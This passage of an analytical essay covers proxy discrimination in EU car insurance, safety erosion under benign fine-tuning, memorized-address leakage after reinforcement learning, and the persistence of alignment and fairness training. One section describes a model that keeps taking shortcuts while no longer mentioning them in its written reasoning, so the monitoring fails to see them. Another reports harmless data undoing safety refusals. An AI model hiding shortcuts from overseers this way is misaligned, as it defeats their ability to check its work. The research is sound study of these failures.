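The *do* marks the difference between changing someone's job, say, and comparing people who already have different jobs and differ in many other ways.

On this definition, deleting the proxy $P$ is sometimes not enough. Suppose each unit of $P$ raises another input $X$ by 0.5, and the model gives $X$ a weight of 2. Even without $P$ as an input, the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of $P$, because $X$ rises. To cancel that effect, the model must include $P$ with a weight of −1. The protected trait can still influence the prediction through $X$ along paths that don't pass through $P$, and the definition allows this.

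Definitions of a proxy give different answers in real cases because people use them for different purposes. Hellman argues that calling an input a proxy for sex is a moral or legal judgement that we should treat its use like the use of sex, and that a correlation can't settle this. EU law treats some criteria as "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, which is a judgement of this kind. Weerts and colleagues cite the *Dekker* case, in which the Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was based on sex. Such direct discrimination is almost always unlawful, but a company can defend a rule that happens to burden one sex more by showing that the rule is proportionate.

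### Car insurance after the ban

The EU's ban on sex-based insurance pricing should be a good test of whether forbidden information returns by other routes, because a whole industry lost a useful input on a known date. The ban resulted from the Test-Achats ruling of 2011 and took effect on 21 December 2012. The British government expected it to raise young women's premiums by up to 25% and lower men's by about 10%, according to HM Treasury's later review, *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019).

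Early figures moved in that direction. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison site, compared quotes for more than 20,000 British drivers before and after the ban. A month after it took effect, women's premiums were up 8% and men's down 6%, and the gap between them had shrunk from 14% to 2%. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose 50%. That same month, Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported a separate study that found a rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19. Young women lost most in both studies, but the estimates of how much differ, and comparison sites have reasons to publish alarming numbers.

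*Did Europe increase insurance premiums?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites an analysis by another comparison site, GoCompare, of seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. After a year, however, women's premiums had fallen by £59 on average, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. Premiums for men and women together had fallen by £146, which implies that men's fell by more than women's.

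The most likely way to reconcile these results is that premiums were falling across the whole market while the gap between men and women closed. The AA's *Gender Neutral Insurance* (2012), a news release from the motoring organisation on the day the ban began, already described premiums as falling. If so, the £59 can't be credited to the ban, and the £9 understates the ban's effect on young women, whose premiums would otherwise have fallen too.

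The Uswitch figures suggest that proxies had mostly not brought the old difference back after a month, since the gap was down to 2%. The remaining 2% is hard to explain, because men and women drive different cars and different distances, so some gap would remain even if no input stood in for sex. A month is also a short time to rebuild a tariff. According to the AA, insurers were reassessing age, occupation, postcode and car model, any of which could carry some information about sex.

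HM Treasury's review, six years on, didn't settle the question either. It found little data on the effects of the ruling, and concluded that one couldn't tell from the final prices men and women paid whether the ban had worked, because insurers had meanwhile found new ways to judge risk, such as the growing use of telematics. Prince and Schwarcz would predict that change when the banned trait stands in for careful driving, but telematics might have spread without the ban.

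The best evidence on proxies comes from before the ban. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, used the 2011 liability premiums of about 25,000 men and 13,000 women at one German insurer. They fitted one pricing formula with sex and one without it, then compared the second with a benchmark that kept the permitted inputs' weights from the first. Any difference from the benchmark is due to permitted inputs acting as proxies for sex.

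| | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in premiums explained | 74.8% | 74.2% |
| The same, if weights may differ by age | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Premium per kilowatt of engine power | €0.294 | €0.306 |
| The same for drivers aged 17–20, if weights may differ by age | €2.10 | €2.31 |

Leaving out sex hardly affected the model's fit and gave engine power slightly more weight, as expected from the formula for omitted-variable bias. Proxy effects were negligible for drivers between about 26 and 65, partly because men and women of those ages already paid roughly the same. They were largest for young women. Before the ban, men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. If an insurer simply dropped sex from its formula, young women would still pay noticeably less than under the benchmark.

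Engine power can't account for much of this in the simplest formula. Men of 21 to 25 had cars about 19 kilowatts more powerful than women's, and at an extra 1.2 cents per kilowatt that comes to 23 cents a year. Other inputs, or a more flexible formula, must account for most of it. Aseervatham and colleagues say an insurer can easily strengthen proxies by letting weights differ by age. Their estimate for the youngest drivers does rise more steeply, though it is based on just over a hundred people.

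They also simulated stronger correlations. At a correlation of 0.6 between the forbidden variable and a permitted one, about 30% of the original gap remained after the ban, close to the 36% in the regression example. In the German data, the strongest correlation with sex was only about 0.31, for engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25. By the same rule of squaring the correlation, a single proxy of that strength would restore about a tenth of the gap.

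This is a simulation of the ban, not a record of what insurers charged after it. It measures how well the formulas reproduce one company's prices but doesn't test how well they predict accidents. Together with the British quotes, it suggests that simply dropping sex from the inputs removed most of the direct difference in price, and that proxies preserved some of it for young drivers. An insurer with telematics, browsing histories and thousands of other inputs might get a different result.

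### Predictors in their own right

Insurers can fairly argue that a powerful engine makes a car more dangerous whoever drives it, so the owner should pay for it even if engine power correlates with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, as quoted by Aseervatham and colleagues, allow factors that correlate with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right".

In the German figures, engine power keeps about 96% of its weight when sex is included in the formula, so banning it would remove a lot of legitimate information and very little about sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons, by contrast, describes shoe size as an unlawful stand-in for sex. Occupation is harder to judge. Pinsent Masons says higher premiums for builders may be indirect discrimination, and in slides for Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) asks whether nurses deserve lower premiums for being nurses or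 whether nursing is a proxy for being a woman.

Prince and Schwarcz's test would show whether a job predicts claims independently of sex. If female nurses claim less than other women, and male nurses less than other men, then it does. But the insurer has to know each customer's sex to run the test, and many EU insurers don't collect it. A rule that keeps forbidden information out of the data also prevents anyone from checking how much of it the other variables have replaced.

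Data can't always show whether a protected trait's influence on a decision is discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues call an input *resolving* if the protected trait influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, Berkeley admitted women at a lower overall rate than men because women applied to more competitive departments, though within departments women did slightly better. This clears the university only if one accepts the choice of department as a fair explanation. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can generally detect influence that bypasses the resolving inputs, because different causal structures can produce the same distribution.

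Prince and Schwarcz would resist this reply for some rules. When a law forbids a trait that really does predict the outcome, they argue, its main purpose is to protect people from a result, such as losing a job over a genetic test, and how that result comes about matters little. A woman who can't get life insurance after reporting domestic abuse is no better off if the model inferred the abuse from her shopping. Their argument is strong against inputs that predict the outcome only because they reveal the forbidden trait, but it doesn't show that an insurer should ignore engines.

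An input can also be both things at once. In the regression, $x_1$ deserves its weight of 1 and owes the other 0.3 to $x_2$. Defending $x_1$ as a legitimate predictor justifies only the weight of 1. (There are ways to estimate the two parts separately and remove the second.)

### When the model stops mentioning it

A constraint limits only the uses of information that it measures. During training, a penalty discourages only changes that raise the measured quantity, so if another change brings in the same information without raising it, the accuracy reward still favours that change. For example, a limit on the weight of one column doesn't restrict the weights of other columns, which may carry the same information. The same thing can happen when the constraint applies to what a language model writes.

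Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model got there. Suppose engineers want to stop a model from taking shortcuts, but penalize only the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning. Before training with the penalty, the model might take 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks and leave 10 of them unmentioned. Afterward, it might take 56 and leave 20 unmentioned.

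The total number of shortcuts has fallen by 44%, but the number that the model doesn't mention has doubled, from 10 to 20. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would report that shortcuts had fallen by 60%.

The reasoning would look just as good if the model now took 70 shortcuts without mentioning them, instead of 20. It would then be taking 106 shortcuts in all, more than before the penalty.

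The formula for training with a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Subtracting $P$ points of reward for mentioning a shortcut divides the odds of a mentioned shortcut, relative to an unmentioned one, by $e^{P/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. It doesn't change the odds of an unmentioned shortcut relative to honest work. If shortcuts still earn reward in other ways, training keeps making the unmentioned ones more common.

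Training could produce the same pattern just by making some sentences less likely, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything and has no representation of a reader to deceive. Similarly, if an insurer's model were penalized for writing "the applicant is a woman", it might stop using the applicant's sex, or it might keep using it without saying so.

Telling these apart takes a measurement that doesn't depend on the reasoning. One could change only the applicant's sex in the file and see whether the quoted price changes.

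## What happens to a norm that later training does not mention

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its product manuals probably has nothing in its data about weapons or other people's private records, so the new task doesn't reward the model for breaking a norm on either subject. In the regression, nothing would then push the forbidden weight up. But a language model's parameters are shared across subjects, so training on manuals can also change its answers to questions about weapons.

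*Benign fine-tuning* is fine-tuning on data that contain nothing harmful and do not mention the norm. Most research on it concerns the norm that a chatbot should refuse harmful requests. In the best-known early work, from 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that ten examples written for the purpose could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary data also weakened it (recounted in Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, *Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026). The ordinary data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions with answers. The damage that Cho and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning is a later case of the same effect.

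### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, on random examples from Alpaca. They started from each model as released and from versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. A separate language model then judged how many of the models' answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe.

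| Model | Extra safety examples | Unsafe answers before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

The models went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, which comes to only 25 training steps.

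One explanation is *gradient conflict*. On this view, a model becomes less safe because some harmless examples happen to push its parameters in nearly the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The first method compares each example's gradient with that of a set of harmful examples. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1's answers that were unsafe after training on each selection.

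| Extra safety examples | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, first ranking | 100 least conflicting, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The least conflicting examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, so conflict makes the loss worse. But even these examples left more than half of the answers unsafe. In the sixth comparison they did 7 points more damage than the random ones, though part of that gap may be noise, since another set of runs with random examples gave 59.6% instead of 63.4%.

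There may be a simpler pressure that the rankings don't capture. The fine-tuning data contained no refusals, so every example showed the model doing what the user asked. A model can fit such data a little better by becoming more likely to comply with any request. One of Guo and colleagues' measurements is consistent with this. They measured at each layer how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher.

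The training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, Llama gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. So whether harmless data causes a collapse after 25 steps depends on how training changes the model.

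Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after training on the 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after the 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's information about harm in place and disrupts the last stage, where that information turns into a refusal. This may be right, but quick recovery is weak evidence for it without a comparison to a model that never had safety training. If that model also learned to refuse from ten examples, the recovery would show only that refusing is easy to teach.

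They also made the models begin each answer with "I'm sorry", which cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one case and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Those words usually introduce a refusal, though, so they would probably make most language models refuse more often.

### How a path can bend into a norm

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the parameters move, to explain why examples that barely conflict with a norm can still damage it.

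They measure the damage $D$ to a norm by how much less probable the model makes the ideal answers. If the model starts at $\theta^*$ and fine-tuning moves it by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's answers to the relevant prompts change when the parameters move in each direction. The theory assumes that $F$ is large in only a few directions. Moving the parameters along one of these directions damages the norm quickly, while moving them along any of the others barely affects it.

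Suppose a norm is sensitive to changes along 100 of a model's 8 billion directions. A random step would then have about one part in 80 million of its squared length along those directions. Fine-tuning steps aren't random, but training on a task unrelated to the norm might still start out in a direction that avoids the sensitive ones.

The trouble comes after the first step. Let $g$ be the new task's gradient at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. After training for a time $t$, the model has moved by

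$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is the original direction, and the second is the bend in the path. Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, $Hg$ can have one. The model then moves along them by a distance proportional to $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to $t^4$.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero, and the norm depends on $b$. Near the start, the new task's loss is $L = -a - ab$. Its slope with respect to $b$ is $-a$, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only $a$. Once $a$ is above zero, raising $b$ also lowers the loss. Early in training, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage to the norm is $\tfrac{1}{2}kb^2$, it comes to about $kt^4/8$, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage. If the slope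 with respect to $b$ had been nonzero from the start, $b$ would have grown in proportion to $t$, and training for twice as long would have done only about four times the damage.

In this example, changing $b$ does not help with the new task at first, but it starts to help as $a$ changes. The norm also depends on $b$, so training on the task eventually affects the norm, even though the task never rewards a forbidden answer.

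The general result rests on several assumptions. The starting model must give the ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions near the starting point also suffice. Both the loss and the model must be smooth, the steps small enough to treat training as a continuous path, and the model still close to where it began. The first step must also miss the sensitive directions almost completely. If $\varepsilon$ is the part that doesn't miss and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bend into the sensitive directions, their lower bound on the drift, weighted by sensitivity, is

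$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

This is negative until $t$ passes $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so even a small initial overlap can hide the fourth-power growth in the early steps, where the approximation is most accurate.

The most important assumption is that $\gamma$ is above zero. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but they prove this only for tasks whose paths bend into the sensitive directions. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning tasks have such paths.

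Their experiments support parts of the theory. They estimated $F$ separately for different parts of the network from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Some of this is automatic, because 100 gradients can't span more than 100 directions. Guo and colleagues more usefully compared 100 examples of refusals with 100 of science questions. The strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. They also found that extra safety training made Llama's refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive across most of the network, yet 100 harmless examples still undid them, which fits the theory less well.

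Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a language model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. With ordinary fine-tuning, 100 random Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.2's rating from 1.11 to 1.76, while 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data raised it to 3.70. This is further evidence that conflict matters. In two LoRA runs, on dialogue summaries and school maths, the rating stayed at 1.10, so harmless fine-tuning didn't always do measurable damage.

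They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. Under ordinary fine-tuning, this overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. But it did not identify the 100 high-conflict Alpaca examples, and under LoRA it was not clearly related to harmfulness. Because the score measures only where a model ended up, it can't show whether the model moved in those directions from the first step or turned toward them later.

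Nobody has yet tested whether the damage grows with $t^4$ or measured $\gamma$ in these models. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature takes too much compute, but a rough check seems feasible. One could save copies of a model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and see whether the damage rises about 16-fold each time the number of steps doubles. One could also estimate $Hg$ by comparing the gradient before and after a single small step.

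### Learning facts and recalling addresses

The curvature theory concerns tasks that start out unrelated to the norm. A harmless task can also exercise an ability that the model needs in order to break the norm.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied email addresses from the American company Enron, whose internal mail became public during a federal investigation. Language models have memorised some of these addresses from their training data. The researchers picked 200 employees whose addresses didn't follow a guessable pattern, such as the first and last name joined by a dot. They asked each model for the addresses ten times in each of five wordings.

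Between the two rounds of testing, the models went through reinforcement learning on 1,052 short factual questions, many about obscure people and things, with answers from Wikipedia. An answer earned the full reward if it contained the right fact. The data contained no email addresses, and the training used no KL penalty.

| Model | Addresses recalled before | After | Requests refused before | After |
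|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

In the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370, or from 31 addresses to 74, while its refusal rate didn't change. In the other two models, refusals fell by 5 or 6 points, which may explain a little of their increase in recall.

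The models weren't simply guessing more. The researchers had also invented 100 employees with made-up addresses, and the models produced none of those addresses. When asked to list any Enron addresses it knew, DeepSeek gave 50 real ones before training and 83 after, and 82% of the addresses it listed were real both times.

This case lies between direct conflict and no conflict. The reward never favoured revealing an address, because no training question asked for one. But it favoured retrieving rare facts about named people and things, such as a date of birth, and retrieving an address takes much the same ability. A parameter change that makes the date of birth easier to recall can therefore do the same for the address. Here the task strengthens an ability the model can use to break the norm, whereas in the two-parameter example the new task came to need a parameter that the norm depended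 on.

DeepSeek refused fewer than one request in ten even before training, so in most cases poor recall protected the private address more than any learned rule did. Violations of a norm against revealing private addresses more than doubled, but if engineers had turned that norm into a constraint on how often the model refuses, DeepSeek would have met it exactly as well as before.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers used one random seed and reported the saved copy of the model with the highest recall, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They also did not do a comparison run that rewarded something like maths. If recall had risen just as much in that run, the cause would be reinforcement learning in general, and the similarity between facts and addresses would matter less.

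### What survived later training

Several groups have taught a model good behaviour and then measured how much of it survived later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report some of the most lasting effects in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for one model, about 1% of the data was invented documents about AI systems that behave well in risky situations. Given a choice between a good and a bad action, this model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents.

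Both models then went through the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, they chose the bad action 9% and 34% of the time, respectively. The later training included about 176,000 safety examples, but most of those dealt with users' misuse of a model, whereas the documents dealt with an AI system's own deception or pursuit of power.

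In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak and colleagues tried the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between a model's broad early training and its later training on particular tasks. At that stage, one copy of the model received 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another received the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third received none. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, without safety training.

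The remaining effect depended on the test. On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On five of seven tests in ordinary conversation, the copy taught good behaviour and the copy taught bad behaviour scored about the same. On all seven, both did at least as well as the copy without documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

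The model may have forgotten what it had learned, but these results could also mean that the documents taught a narrow lesson that lasted and never carried over to conversation. On the multiple-choice questions, the score of the copy taught good behaviour stayed constant or fell only slightly throughout reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues measured persistence with the same kind of questions, so the persistence they found may not extend to conversation either.

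Reinforcement learning on the desired behaviour itself may make that behaviour more likely to persist through later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model by reinforcement learning, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and a comparison model to give bad medical advice.

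This later training was harmful, but it gave no examples about the model's conduct outside medicine. On three broader tests of conduct, scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 for the comparison model, but by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 for the model with the rewarded traits. The traits gave much less protection on two medical tests, where the new training pushed directly against good answers. Scores on those tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30 without the traits and by 0.31 and 0.21 with them.

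However, the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also reports that good behaviour survived reinforcement learning, in a small Anthropic model trained on documents about the company's written principles. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced the norm instead of leaving it alone.

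Two studies of compassion for animals found much greater losses. Compassion is useful for studying persistence because ordinary training data rarely mention it, though it isn't a norm in the sense used here because it doesn't forbid any information. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% on a test about animal welfare, and the other scored 40.4%.

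After 2,500 unrelated examples, the copy trained on the documents scored 47.9% and the other copy scored 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, so the documents' advantage had almost disappeared. Both scores rose during the second half of this training, although the examples had nothing to do with animals. The test therefore seems to measure general skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so the gap between the copies is a better measure of the documents' remaining effect than either score alone.

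Seawell and colleagues asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion, and tested it on 30 questions in English.

| Later training | Examples | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% |
| Copying answers to coding tasks | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Copying answers to general requests (Dolly) | 5,000 | 35.7% |
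| Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 1,500 | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general requests | 1,500 | 15.4% |

Supervised training on code raised the score by 5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on general requests cut it by 24.5 points. Seawell and colleagues suggest that general requests rely on the same internal representations as compassion, while code mostly relies on others.

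But reinforcement learning on code halved the score with less than a third as many examples, so training on code doesn't reliably preserve the value. This is also the opposite of Cho and colleagues' result for refusals, which reinforcement learning damaged much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The two coding runs used different methods, amounts of data and learning rates, and the two reinforcement-learning runs used different reward models, so it's hard to attribute the losses to any one cause.

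Part of the loss after training on Dolly may reflect a general decline or a change of style. The trained model also did worse on control questions about things that plainly can't suffer, scoring 22% compared with the starting model's 56%. When asked how to manage wild horses on a farm, it gave a short answer about permits, fences and the cost of a cull. A model that has learned to answer briefly and stick to the question will mention animal welfare less often, even if its values haven't changed.

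The amount of earlier training might explain some of the differences between these studies. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, Korbak and colleagues 340 million, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh about 5 million. The order of training also differed, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of early training. No study has varied the amounts of norm training and later training separately with the same model and tests.

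### Directed pressure or forgetting?

Violations can rise during later training for two reasons. Under *directed pressure*, breaking the norm improves the model's score, so training keeps increasing violations until more of them would no longer improve it. Under *forgetting*, breaking the norm doesn't improve the score, but training on the new task changes parameters that the norm depended on. Forgetting should also damage other abilities that the task doesn't use, and it should not increase violations further once the norm is gone.

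Data that never mention a norm can still favour answers that ignore it, so later training may weaken the norm through more than forgetting. Forgetting seems to explain part of the drop in refusals after the fine-tuning by Guo and colleagues, because the models' general knowledge declined too. But the data may also have pushed the models away from refusing, since every example rewarded compliance. Helpfulness training may likewise weaken compassion in both ways. Seawell and colleagues point out that the reward model they used in reinforcement learning on general requests might give lower scores to unrequested remarks about animals.

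To tell the two apart, researchers can keep the training material the same and change only what they reward. To find out why their model had improved, Jagadeesh and colleagues reran the training on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. The original reward significantly improved 7 of 10 test results, and the substitute improved none, so the conversations alone could not explain the gains.

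The same design would work for erosion. Starting from one model that has learned not to use a private record, researchers could train two copies on the same questions for the same number of steps. For the first copy, the record would help to predict the answer. For the second, they would shuffle the records among people, so that each question still came with a record but the record no longer helped. In the regression, shuffling the forbidden input in this way lowers the shadow price at the obedient model from 0.32 to zero. A rise in violations that appeared in both copies would point to forgetting, and any further rise in the first copy would point to directed pressure. (The control run by Khursheed and colleagues, which swapped the rewarded harmful requests for harmless ones, was a step in this direction, but it changed the requests as well as the reward.)

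To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers could teach both copies a second rule unrelated to the task, such as always writing dates in a certain format, and use the drop in how often they follow it to estimate ordinary forgetting. They should also compare the copies at points where each has moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence on the same prompts. Otherwise the first copy might break the norm more often just because it had more to learn and so changed more.

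## What fairness studies find after retraining

Researchers can study erosion more closely in fairness research than in work on chatbots, because they can measure a classifier's accuracy and its treatment of different groups on the same test data. Fairness norms also have exact definitions. *Demographic parity* requires a model to give the favourable decision to the same share of each group. A bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants, for example, would have to approve equal numbers of men and women. *Equal opportunity* requires equal shares only among people who merit the decision, such as borrowers who would repay a loan.

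| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Get a loan | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 24 |

The bank lends to 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. It meets equal opportunity exactly, because it lends to 80% of the men and 80% of the women who would repay. Many studies also use *equalized odds*, which further requires that people who wouldn't repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The bank fails this, since it lends to 12 of the 40 men who wouldn't repay (30%) and 6 of the 70 women who wouldn't (9%).

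Training for accuracy affects these norms differently. A perfect predictor would lend to exactly the 60 men and 30 women who would repay, which would meet equal opportunity and equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 30 percentage points. When the groups would repay at different rates, demographic parity conflicts with accuracy however good the model gets. Equal opportunity conflicts with accuracy only while predictions are imperfect, and more training can sometimes narrow the gap.

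### Three kinds of later training

"Retraining" a fair model can mean several things, and the earlier argument about gradients at a binding constraint leads us to expect a different result from each.

| Later training | What it can change | Expected effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A new output layer on a frozen representation | Only the last layer | Violations rise only as far as the representation still carries information about the group |
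| Full fine-tuning without the fairness term | Every parameter | Violations rise from the first step if the constraint was binding |
| Retraining on new data with the fairness term kept | Every parameter | Violations stay low if the penalty is strong enough for the new data |

A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before its last layer turns them into a prediction. Freezing it stops later training from changing how the network computes those numbers. The *fairness term* is the part of the loss that penalises violations.

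New data can also widen or narrow a gap even if nobody changes the model. A bank that opens branches in another region may start lending to men and women at different rates because different people apply.

### A new output layer on a frozen representation

An output layer can't recover information about the group if the representation contains none, but in practice a trace usually remains. Suppose the frozen representation in the earlier regression contains the permitted input $x_1$ and a second number equal to $0.05\,x_2$. An output layer with a weight of 10 on the second number restores the full forbidden weight of 0.5 on $x_2$. Plain gradient descent learns this weight slowly, because shrinking an input by a factor of 20 makes its effective weight grow 400 times more slowly at first. A short period of training would leave the norm almost intact, but a long one might not.

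Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, prove a limit of this kind. If the two groups make up shares $p$ and $q$ of the population, then

$$\text{gap in average score} \;\le\; \frac{M}{2pq}\,\mathrm{dcov}(Z, R).$$

Here $\mathrm{dcov}(Z,R)$ is the distance covariance between the group $Z$ and the representation $R$, which is zero only when the two are independent. $M$ limits how sharply the output layer's score can change with small differences in the representation. The factor in front is $2M$ for groups of equal size and about $5.6M$ when one group makes up a tenth of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for small minorities.

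Shi and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on distance covariance. They then froze the representation and replaced the output layer with one trained only for accuracy. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of cases that the model classified correctly, computed separately for each true answer and then averaged. For yes-or-no tasks, a gap of zero means equalized odds.

| Task and groups | Gap without a fairness term | Gap of the fair model | Gap with a new output layer |
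|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Bank deposits, by age | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| Occupation from a biography, by sex | 15.59 | 9.01 | 9.52 |
| Sentiment of a text, by dialect | 38.95 | 10.47 | 10.93 |
| Wavy hair in a photograph, by sex | 29.14 | 3.49 | 5.49 |

Every gap widened, as we would expect if training for accuracy recovers whatever group information is left, but most widened only slightly. On the biographies and the photographs, the models kept about 92% of their improvement in fairness, and on the sentiment task they kept 98%. The bank model ended up slightly less fair than one trained without any fairness term, though its fairness had barely improved before retraining.

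The photographs gave the largest change, an increase of 2 points. A photograph of a face usually shows whether the person is a man or a woman, and hair is related to sex, so a model can use that information to become more accurate. The frozen layers had stopped passing most of it on, and the new output layer had no direct access to the pixels. If training could have changed the frozen layers too, it could have restored the missing information, because the photographs still contained it.

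Shi and colleagues trained the new output layers only for accuracy, yet accuracy fell on four of the five tasks, by up to 0.65 percentage points. The remaining group information was probably of little use for prediction, so we can't tell from this experiment how a new layer would behave if a representation kept more useful information about the group.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) varied the fairness penalty both before and after a model changed hands. They call the later stage fine-tuning, but it changed only the last layer, so their results also concern a frozen representation. Their networks had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs without relying on the background. The background was a useful clue in this data, because two thirds of the birds on water backgrounds were water birds, compared with half of those on land backgrounds. They trained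 more than 10,000 models, with penalties from zero to 25.6 at each stage.

A later developer could undo the original fairness. Hopkins and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that the new model can violate the norm much more than the old one did only if its output layer has large weights. This fits the example with the trace of $x_2$, where the output layer needed a weight of 10.

Undoing the norm did not restore everything the original penalty had removed. The stronger the first developer's penalty, the less accuracy the later developer could get at any given level of fairness. The later developer's choice of fairness measure mattered much less. A frozen representation can therefore preserve both a norm and the accuracy lost to it. Hopkins and colleagues drew the photographs for both stages from the same distribution, so a change in the data can't explain these results. But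 they analysed the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, so we can't infer how far an average model's gap widened once the penalty was gone.

### Fine-tuning every parameter without the fairness term

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of full fine-tuning in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, to detect hate speech. Such detectors often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". To reduce this, they penalised the model according to how much its prediction changed when they removed the word for the group.

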